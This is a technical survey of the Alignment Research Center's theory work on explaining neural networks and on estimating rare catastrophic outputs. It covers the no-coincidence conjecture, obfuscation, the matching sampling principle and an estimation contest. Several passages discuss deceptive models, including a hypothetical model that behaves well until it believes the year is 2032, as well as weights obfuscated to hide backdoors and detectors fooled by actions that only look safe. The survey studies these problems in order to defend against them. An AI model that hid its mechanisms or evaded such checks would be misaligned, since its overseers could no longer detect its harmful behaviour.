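A refutation would show that some circuits have property P without any explanation that is both short enough to write down and quick enough to check. It would be weaker evidence about neural networks, because the counterexamples might be circuits that nobody would build and no training process would produce. Every trained network is the output of a program that ran on a training set and a random seed, but no single family of circuits that an efficient program can generate is enough to refute the conjecture.

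Read literally, the conjecture also fails for a reason unrelated to explanations. When n = 1, a random circuit is a single gate, which has property P if it sends all four inputs that end in 0 to the four outputs that end in 1. This is true of 4! × 4! = 576 of the 40,320 possible gates, or one in 70. V would have to accept all of these, so it couldn't reject 99% of random circuits. Requiring the 99% rejection rate only for large n solves this, and ARC would presumably accept the change.

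The conjecture could also be true for an unsatisfying reason. If every large circuit with property P had a short, fast program that generates it, the compression verifier would establish the conjecture, but its advice would only describe how to generate the circuit, not explain why property P holds. A proof that NP = coNP would be similarly unsatisfying, because every circuit with property P would then have a certificate, including circuits that have the property by luck.

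ARC hopes for a verifier whose advice points out the structure behind property P. Even such a verifier would guarantee only that this advice exists for every circuit with the property, but not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

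## Program obfuscation: explanations that exist but may be impossible to find

Cryptographers know how to build circuits whose explanations are short and easy to check but, as far as anyone can tell, infeasible to find. They do this with program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but hides how it works.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Suppose a program takes a whole number x and outputs 1 if x² leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, and 0 otherwise. A second program is identical except that it tests for remainder 3. Squares always leave remainder 0 or 1, so both programs always output 0. An indistinguishability obfuscator would turn each into scrambled code, and no efficient algorithm could tell which program the code came from much better than by guessing, even given both originals. The same must hold for every pair of programs with equal size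 and identical behaviour. It need not hold for a version that tests for remainder 1, which anyone can recognise by running it on x = 1.

Cryptographers originally hoped for something stronger, virtual black-box obfuscation, in which the scrambled code reveals only what you could learn by running it on inputs of your choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs, and proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) instead, as Wichs and Zirdelis recount in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*. In a simplified version of the proof, program A outputs a secret b when given another secret a, and 0 otherwise. Program B takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone with the code of A, however scrambled, can give it to B and get 1. Someone who can only run A on chosen inputs will almost certainly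 never guess a, so they can't tell A from a program that always outputs 0.

For years nobody knew whether even iO was possible. In the first proposals, from 2013 onwards, the obfuscated program ran the original instructions in an algebraically encoded form, and researchers found attacks on many of these proposals. Then, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator and proved it secure under four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. One is roughly that large systems of random linear equations are hard to solve when a small share of the answers are wrong. Their later survey describes a version that needs only three assumptions.

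These constructions are far too slow to use. According to Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, the overhead makes general obfuscation a purely theoretical tool. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, add that the security guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of the program's input. The underlying problems have to be hard enough to make up for this, and a 1,000-word chatbot prompt is more than 10,000 bits long.

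Michael Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center in 2026 that most cryptographers believe iO exists. A large quantum computer could break one of the 2020 assumptions, which concerns a particular kind of group. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether the weaknesses they announced in December 2026 affect such groups. If they do, the known proofs would fail, but other constructions might still be secure.

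### What obfuscation hides

If a developer could obfuscate a network's weights, no efficient analysis could learn more from the obfuscated weights than from any equivalent network of the same size as the original. Suppose two networks of equal size compute the same function, but one has a tidy design and the other is tangled. No efficient analysis could tell their obfuscated copies apart, so an efficient method that could explain the tidy network's copy would also work on the tangled network's copy.

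Winer describes the barrier as an inability to learn anything about the original algorithm beyond its input-output behaviour. "Behaviour" here has to mean the complete table of inputs and outputs, including inputs that nobody will ever try. Someone studying obfuscated code may still learn facts about that table that no feasible amount of testing would reveal, and a safety guarantee depends on these facts. So the definition of iO does not immediately rule out useful explanations of obfuscated networks.

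ARC's proof that property P is coNP-hard to decide illustrates the problem. For every unsatisfiable ordinary circuit D, the reversible circuit that ARC builds from D always flips the last n bits. It therefore behaves exactly like a plain circuit that flips the last n bits and is padded with useless gates to the same size.

Now suppose that reversible circuits have an indistinguishability obfuscator, and that some efficient search reliably finds advice that V accepts for obfuscated copies of the plain circuit. The search must succeed about as often on obfuscated copies of circuits built from any unsatisfiable D, because otherwise its success rate would distinguish them from copies of the plain circuit. We could then try to test whether D is unsatisfiable by building the reversible circuit, obfuscating it and checking whether the search succeeds. This test can't be reliable unless every problem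 in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which hardly any theorist believes. So for some satisfiable D, the search must also find advice that V accepts, even though the circuit lacks property P.

An efficient search on obfuscated circuits must therefore either miss some explanations or find "explanations" for circuits that lack property P. The no-coincidence conjecture allows such mistakes because obfuscated circuits can be a tiny share of all circuits. But advice that can be mistaken in this way is no use to someone who needs to know whether a particular circuit has property P.

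This argument depends on NP being hard. Canetti and colleagues point out that iO would exist even if P = NP, because an obfuscator could efficiently find a standard form for every circuit and output it. But π would also be easy to find, because checking a proposed π is efficient, which puts the search in NP.

### Why the conjecture survives

None of this refutes the conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists. As with other circuits that an efficient program can generate, the advice π can record how the circuit was made. Suppose C is a simple circuit that flips every bit, and an obfuscator turns it into a random-looking circuit C′. The advice for C′ can be C, a short proof that C has property P, and the random bits r that the obfuscator used. V checks the proof, reruns the obfuscator on C with r, and accepts if the result is exactly C′. Because obfuscation doesn't change behaviour,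 C′ must also have property P.

The proof about C matters for soundness because V accepts some circuits that lack property P, and a random circuit might be an obfuscated copy of one of them. If heuristic advice about C were enough, V might accept too many random circuits. If C has only a heuristic explanation, the compression verifier can still accept C′ when C and r together take fewer bits to describe than C′.

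The person who obfuscated C has this advice from the start, just as someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors. Anyone who receives only C′ has to search for the advice. Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure that makes interpretability feasible. Obfuscation weakens that inference, since the structure may be detectable only to someone who already has the advice. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that AI models can be obfuscated in the worst case.

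### Local mixing

Most obfuscators produce ordinary circuits, whereas ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits with exactly 3n wires. Canetti and colleagues work directly with reversible circuits and keep the number of wires the same. Their method, local mixing, repeatedly replaces a few gates with a random group that computes the same function.

For example, suppose one gate flips wire 2 if wire 1 is 1, and the next flips wire 3 if wire 2 is 1. You can reverse their order if you add a third gate that flips wire 3 if wire 1 is 1. To check this replacement, you only have to try all eight settings of the three wires. Mixing can also insert any gate twice in a row, because each gate in these circuits undoes itself.

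A single replacement is easy to undo, and so are repeated replacements if they are too simple. Most pairs of gates in a large circuit don't affect each other, so a naive version would mainly reorder such pairs, which an attacker could undo by sorting the gates into a standard order. Replacing pairs that do interact leaves recognisable clusters of gates. Canetti and colleagues therefore propose an "inflationary" stage, which replaces small groups of gates with slightly larger ones, followed by a "kneading" stage, which replaces larger groups with others of the same size to spread the added redundancy through the circuit. They stress that their analysis is far from rigorous.

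What they do prove is that an obfuscator for random reversible circuits would be enough to build one for all circuits, under a new assumption. The construction has three steps:

1. Obfuscate a random circuit twice, and join one copy to the reverse of the other. The combined circuit leaves every input unchanged.
2. Repeat this until the combined circuit happens to begin with a gate you want to hide. Remove that gate, and the remaining gates compute the same function as the gate did.
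3. Do this for every gate in the original circuit, join the pieces in order, and obfuscate again around each join.

The new assumption is roughly that nobody can efficiently distinguish a long circuit, chosen at random from those that compute a given function, from one made by splitting the computation at some point, inserting a random circuit and its reverse there, and randomising the two halves separately. Canetti and colleagues warn that even if the assumption is false, there may be no efficient way to show it, because nobody knows how to generate these circuits efficiently. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation*, a 2026 paper, extends the approach to quantum circuits but also gives no concrete scheme that meets its local-mixing assumptions.

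For a circuit obfuscated by local mixing, π can start with the simple circuit and list every replacement, and V can check them one at a time. If a polynomial-length list of this kind connected every two equivalent circuits of the same size, it would certify their equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. Canetti and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that local moves connect all such circuits. A forerunner of their paper, *Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023), argues that the space of equivalent circuits generally splits into disconnected sectors. A counterexample to ARC's conjecture could not be a short sequence of moves away from any simple circuit with property P, so mixing such a circuit for a reasonable time will never produce one.

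### Searching for parts of a network

Obfuscated networks are artificial, but some searches that interpretability researchers would like to run on ordinary networks are also intractable in the worst case. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studied searches for the neurons responsible for a behaviour. Researchers call these groups circuits, but this section uses "subnetworks" to avoid confusion with circuits of logic gates.

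The table gives some of their results for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that forms part of every transformer. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, so an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

| What the researcher wants | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A subnetwork of limited size that gives the same output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
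| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every subnetwork able to give the output by itself | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives removing any k neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small | coNP-hard |
| A subnetwork of any size that gives the same output, plus one neuron it can't lose | Polynomial time | Open |

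The problem in the top row is harder for all inputs than for one because even checking an answer is difficult. For one input, you can run the subnetwork once and compare its output with the full network's. When the subnetwork has to match on all inputs, any input you haven't tested could be a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain "interpretability illusions", in which a subnetwork matches the model on a test set but not elsewhere. They also show that several of these problems remain hard when the network has few layers, or when an approximate answer is enough.

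The last row is easy because you can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Many of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so makes little difference, suits this easier problem but is unlikely to solve the harder ones.

An earlier paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), studied how hard it is, in models of biological circuits, to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour with all the others switched off. Finding this set, or even one within a logarithmic factor of its size, is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

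Most of these results depend on requiring the answer to be small. Without a size limit, a subnetwork that gives the right output always exists, since the whole network is one. ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network, so the theorems don't show that its search is intractable. They are also worst-case results, so they show only that some networks are hard to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but say the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

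### Finding the explanation alongside the model

Training differs from obfuscation because it changes the weights to improve the model's performance and ordinarily doesn't reward hiding how the model works. In 2022, Christiano used the training process to argue that finding an explanation should be no harder than finding the model.

Given a formal definition of explanation and an efficient way to score candidates, finding an explanation becomes a search problem, like training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Suppose one of its behaviours, such as a tendency to use "happy" and "smile" together, has an explanation with no more parameters than that. If a developer found the model by trying every possible setting of its weights, they could find the explanation the same way in no more time. Real training works by small steps, so the argument has to apply to each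 step. When a small change improves the model, a change of similar size should update the explanation. Christiano thought that if this held for a search that tries random small changes, it would very plausibly hold for gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates how to adjust all the weights at once.

But explanations can be larger than the rules of the system they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. About 200 bits can describe the game, but some regularity in its behaviour might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano's example is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves diagonally and so creates correlations between distant parts of the grid. Gliders don't appear in the rules. But they can create a large correlation only if they often arise by chance, and in that case a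 search through random small patterns will find them with no more computation than it takes to simulate the grid. A glider fits into a 3 × 3 square, and 16 of the 512 ways of filling such a square are gliders.

Christiano called the general claim plausible but said he had neither a strong argument that it held in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. He also thought its failure might point to a deeper problem. If no efficient method can tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same result, it might be impossible to train a detector to distinguish between actions that keep people safe and actions that only fool the cameras, even with perfect labels for every example.

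Both halves of the argument have gaps. Exhaustive search finds any explanation no larger than the model, but it takes exponential time, so nobody trains networks this way. Gradient descent is fast because small changes to the weights tend to improve performance steadily, but nobody has shown that explanations improve in the same way. The glider argument works for patterns common enough to affect average behaviour, but a mechanism that matters only on very rare inputs could have almost no effect on the average, so a search using the same amount of compute might miss it.

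Obfuscated networks show why the search for an explanation has to run alongside training. Someone who keeps a record while obfuscating a network already has an explanation, but someone who starts from the finished weights may never find it. Winer accepts that if weights could be adversarially obfuscated, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. He describes watching training and noting each new structure as it appears in the weights. Whenever the model learns a fact, such as one about chemistry or which moves work in Go, the estimator's advice should come to include it too. The estimator could then account for that fact if the model's harmful plan relied on it.

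Winer suggests that the advice may include a record of how a network was trained. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is in principle the output of a short program and a random seed. Running that program takes as long as training did, so the advice might also include longer programs that reproduce the network faster. One such program could start from the weights saved halfway through training and carry out only the second half.

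### If training produces a tangle

Training differs from obfuscation because it starts with random weights and changes the network's behaviour at every step, whereas an obfuscator starts with a circuit that somebody understands and preserves its behaviour throughout. A complete record of training therefore proves where the weights came from but not what they will do, and a deceptive model has just as complete a record as an honest one.

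Watching training helps only if it is feasible to update an explanation of the network after each step, using the previous explanation and the change in the weights. This could fail even if nobody deliberately obfuscates the network. A step may change billions of weights slightly, and the combined effect may depend on interactions that the existing explanation doesn't cover. Small gaps could then build up over millions of steps until the explanation no longer accounted for the model's behaviour. Training is unlikely to produce any of the known obfuscators, because their overhead is enormous, but a network could still be too tangled to explain without cryptographic protection.

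David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raised a related doubt in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation has limited capacity, so the search for one has to be selective about what it includes. Training selects what goes into the model by keeping whatever improves performance. But an explanation has to cover scheming even if scheming doesn't improve performance, while leaving out countless irrelevant details. Matolcsi saw no way to design a search that would do this.

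In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan no longer needs such choices. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes to learn, during training, a single explanation of about the same size that helps an estimator answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would handle unstructured details through its own computation, and could receive a little extra advice for a very specific question. ARC has a rough formal statement of this hope. The researcher called this version bolder and easier to falsify, and said it makes explaining networks in purely computational settings a separate problem on which ARC could clearly fail.

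Even if the plan works, it needs access to the training process. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights has no record of how they developed, and whoever trained the model may have obfuscated part of it on purpose. A theorem based on obfuscation also shows that no efficient defence can detect every backdoor planted in a general circuit.

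## The matching sampling principle: estimating a network's behaviour without sampling it

The matching sampling principle is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjecture that, given a network's weights and some advice, an algorithm can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. ARC adopted this kind of estimation as a goal in 2025 because researchers can test it. ARC hopes to build up an explanation of a network during training, but the no-coincidence conjecture offers no way to measure how good such an explanation is, since a verifier only accepts or rejects. ARC's list of properties for a heuristic estimator also includes no standard of accuracy.

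ARC wants such estimates for a form of adversarial training. A developer would first build a catastrophe detector C, perhaps out of existing AI models, that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer would then search for kinds of input on which the model often triggers C, while training the model to trigger it less. Both steps need the probability that a random input leads to catastrophe. If catastrophes are very rare, estimating that probability by running the model on random inputs is impractical.

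Suppose that C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see a single case. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes only 3 million runs. (A reasonably accurate estimate needs perhaps a hundred times as many runs by either method.)

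This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single mechanism in the model makes them all hold together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. An estimator that assumes independence therefore needs advice describing any such mechanism.

### Stating the principle

Let M be an architecture, the layout of a network without particular weights, and θ the weights. To keep the statement simple, ARC treats the detector as part of the network, so M(θ, x) is a single number for each string of input bits x. The estimator G receives θ, an advice string π and a tolerance ε.

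ARC's first attempt at the principle was that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is a π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, and for every ε above zero:

- G runs in time at most proportional to the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs;
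- G is mechanistic.

For example, ε = 0.01 allows time for about 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 1/4, so G's error can be at most 0.005.

This version fails because π can contain the answer. For any θ, someone could write the network's average output into π, and G could copy it without analysing anything.

ARC's solution is to require G to answer many questions about the same network. The network now takes two inputs, a random context c and the original x. G has to estimate the average output over all x for the given c, and its error only has to be small on average over c:

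E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(θ, c, x))]

The rest of the statement stays the same. Because π can't depend on c, it can no longer contain the answer. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many for π to list.

ARC doesn't require G to be accurate for every c, because c could be the code of a program that the network runs on x. G would then have to analyse arbitrary programs without any advice about them.

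Ordinary sampling meets the time and error requirements by definition, so the principle would be trivial if it didn't also require G to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

### What "mechanistic" means

Suppose π contains only a simple heuristic argument that the network's average output is 0. G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling algorithm would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, because nothing in π connects those 100 inputs with the others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but G should not return 1 until π contains that explanation.

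Michael Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center extends this rule to the network's parts. An estimator must never assume that a neuron, or any complicated object derived from the network, behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. Otherwise a deceptive mechanism that behaves well on the tested inputs could make the estimate wrong for the rest.

The rule does allow randomness. In Winer's example, every whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we presume the scores behave like independent coin tosses, our initial estimate is 0. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to −40. Sampling gives an estimate of −40/1,000 = −0.04. The mechanistic estimate keeps 0 for every unchecked number, which gives −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004.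 If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of 0, so the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate.

Winer accepts that an estimator like this could perform terribly if the scores didn't behave like coin tosses. ARC claims that π could then contain an argument to correct it. Winer notes that the Riemann hypothesis would justify presuming independence in this case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis as a special case, so such totals grow hardly any faster than they would for coin tosses.

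These examples clarify the idea but don't define it, so the matching sampling principle is not yet a mathematical statement that anyone could prove or refute. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. As a rough test, they ask whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though they admit this test isn't entirely correct.

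### Why ARC expects it to hold

Random sampling works well on any network because the samples are usually representative. ARC argues that a mechanistic estimator can compete with sampling, starting with the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50% for how often the circuit outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference is too large to be chance, so ARC infers that something about the circuit's structure explains it.

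Different gates may share inputs, in which case π can describe the resulting correlations. Or it may be that only the first ten input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. In that case, nothing explains the 49%. π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G finds the figure by trying all 1,024 settings.

If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check half the settings and count the rest as 50/50. When the outputs behave like coin tosses, this gives a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Sampling's typical error is at least twice as large whatever the number of runs. But the example also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, since an explanation can't help much where the remaining behaviour is patternless.

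For rare events, matching sampling is a very low standard. If a catastrophe has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about ε²p. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below ε². With time for a million runs, answering 0 is therefore good enough for any catastrophe rarer than about one in a million. ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, including trained networks, but the principle doesn't imply this.

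### Finding the explanation during training

The principle says only that a suitable π exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires someone to be able to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s), where the seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data. For each architecture there must again be an estimator G. For every T, there must then be an explaining algorithm E such that:

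- E turns the same seed s into an advice string E(s), in time at most proportional to T's;
- given T(s) and E(s), G is mechanistic and keeps to the same time limit as before;
- averaged over both c and s, G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance.

If E takes exactly as long as T, explaining the model doubles the computation needed to produce it, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe. Since E has the seed, it can follow every step of training, including any that obfuscates the weights. The version without training is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can choose the worst possible weights and E can choose the most helpful advice.

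G doesn't have to check that π is true in either version. This differs greatly from the no-coincidence conjecture, in which V must reject almost all random circuits whatever the advice. In ARC's example, T tries many random weights until it finds some whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can detect this and report it in π, but may have no short proof of it. To let G check such claims, ARC would have to multiply the time limit by the length of θ, a factor of more than a billion for a network with a billion weights. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible.

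ARC relies instead on the error bound, which covers whatever advice E produces. But the bound is an average over seeds, so if one training run in a million produced a dangerous model, G could be badly wrong about that model and still satisfy the bound.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC began with problems whose parameters are random rather than trained, so there is no special structure to explain and π can be empty. In one, k random vectors each divide space in half, and the task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all k. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ, but the true probability depends on the angles between the vectors. For two vectors 60° apart, it is 1/3 rather than 1/4.

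ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each vector in turn, it multiplies the function by another that is 1 on the vector's positive side and 0 on its negative side, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d. Finally, it calculates the exact average of the last polynomial. The limit d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions with time for a million samples, d is 3. The obvious way to find each polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴. ARC reduced this to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by using a more convenient family of polynomials.

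The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains how the same approach works for other products of random functions. One example is estimating what share of assignments satisfies every condition in a logical formula, where each condition is random and involves three variables. For both half-spaces and formulas, ARC's methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors.

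ARC had also listed the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s among its 2025 results, but this case turned out to be trivial. For an n × n matrix, such a permanent is a sum of n! products (3.6 million when n is 10), each 1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others. The average product is so close to 0 that estimating it as 0 is more accurate than averaging any random sample of fewer than n! products. For matrices of 0s and 1s, the products are correlated, and ARC's estimator is still further behind sampling.

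All these methods depend on the problem being highly symmetric. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces if the vectors are more likely to point in some directions than others, or if a learning algorithm chose them.

### Wide random networks

The main result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in every layer and normally distributed inputs. The task is to estimate a given network's average output from its weights, without running it.

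The method is cumulant propagation, which estimates means, covariances and higher-order relations among the neurons one layer at a time. ARC proposed it in 2022, and the version in the paper adds two refinements. It calculates relations that involve the same neuron more than once more precisely, because they tend to be much larger than relations among different neurons. It also tracks one extra total when the highest order, K, is odd. These refinements are needed for the error to keep shrinking as the networks get wider. The resulting mean squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so for K = 3 doubling the width makes it eight times smaller.

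Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run of the network takes about n² steps. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and squared errors no larger than about 1/n². It doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the method is faster than sampling.

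The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used about 17 billion random runs to find the true averages. At width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With four layers, the method had an advantage over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of compute. With eight layers, it became worse than sampling once K reached 4.

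These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In wall-clock time, the method is often slower than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to the code not having been seriously optimised for hardware.

### Estimating rare events

ARC was interested in rare events before it formulated the principle. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a deceptive model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to forge convincing evidence of the date, and a clever model might spot inconsistencies in fake newspaper articles. If they could estimate very small probabilities, they could instead randomly fill in details they don't know, such as the president's name, and only a tiny share of the articles would have to be convincing. An estimator might find three neurons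 that each detect a different detail and work out what happens when all three fire, even if nobody knows an input that makes them do so.

Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried a simpler version of this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers with one to four layers. Each input was a string of independently chosen tokens (words or parts of words). The rare event was that the model's top prediction for the next token matched a token chosen in advance, such as "tree". Its probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model roughly 100,000 times.

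Their best method that used the model's internals split the final layer's activity on each run into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 100,000 runs provide 10 billion plausible combinations, and a sorting trick can count how many produce the target token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before.

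On random networks, cumulant propagation does much better. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, so that each output showed how often a value exceeded 3. With K = 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Its relative error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost always miss. It still beat the other methods tested at probabilities down to about one in 50 million.

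Better estimates of rare events could also change training. Ordinary training adjusts a network using its loss on sampled inputs, so a rare but disastrous failure may never influence it. Training on a mechanistic estimate of the loss could reduce the failure's probability before it ever happens. As a first test, the researchers trained a network of width 8 in this way to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method's accuracy is guaranteed only while the weights are random.

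### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

On 28 May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these results, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in its last layer, within a fixed limit on computation. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

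Phase 1 began in June with a larger prize pool of over $150,000 and networks of 32 layers, up from 8 in the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. One reason, according to a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), is that errors in cumulant propagation build up from layer to layer. With K = 3, the method's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

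Several successful teams ran each network on 66,048 fixed directions, chosen so that averaging over them gives the exact answer for any polynomial of degree up to 5. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score 4.2 times better than a Monte Carlo reference, including credit for using less than the full budget. It is unclear whether this method is mechanistic. It passes ARC's rough test because it involves no random sampling. But it assumes that the network's behaviour in the tested directions is representative, which Winer's rule allows only with a separate reason to believe it.

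One team improved cumulant propagation by replacing the compute-intensive fourth-order calculation with a compressed summary. The error at 32 layers was 77% lower than with ARC's K = 3 method, according to an August update to *A technique census of Phase 1*. It was still about eight times that of the fixed directions.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, saying they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. ARC's researchers conjecture that cumulant propagation's error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, and the results so far fit this conjecture.

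| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Cumulant propagation's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's paper | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| ARC's paper | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| ARC's paper | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling with K = 4 |
| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Behind methods based on sampling |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | One entry around tenth place |

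A one-person team, 504aldo, described its Phase 2 entry in *Everything we tried*. The entry used K = 3 and about a quarter of the permitted computation. Its ranking was provisional, because the organisers decide the prizes by running each team's final program on new networks. Phase 2 closed on 17 October. A participant wrote on the forum that the winners were due on 15 November, but no final ranking seems to be public as of early December 2026.

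The Phase 1 results show that ARC's advantage over sampling is limited to networks that are wide for their depth. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, because someone may still find a better mechanistic method for deep networks.

### Trained networks, recurrent networks and real data

The principle is meant to apply far beyond random networks. It would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and making the methods work on real-world data.

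ARC compares the task to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step is an inductive step. Cumulant propagation treats a layer's activity as a bell curve and then tracks the simplest deviations from it, but training can make particular complicated deviations much more important. ARC suspects that π could indicate which ones to track, and that an algorithm could update π after every training step, but ARC hasn't worked out how.

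In 2025 the Alignment Research Center made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and training sets only the second. In this method, π lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network's output before the last activation function. The estimator must also sum an infinite series that depends on those coefficients, which ARC can do by brute force only when the hidden layer is far larger than the input.

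Another idea is to treat trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which π would describe. This description would compress the weights, so the idea resembles the compression verifier for the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC no longer thinks the idea works quite as first stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the useful structure might then be in the scrambled result.

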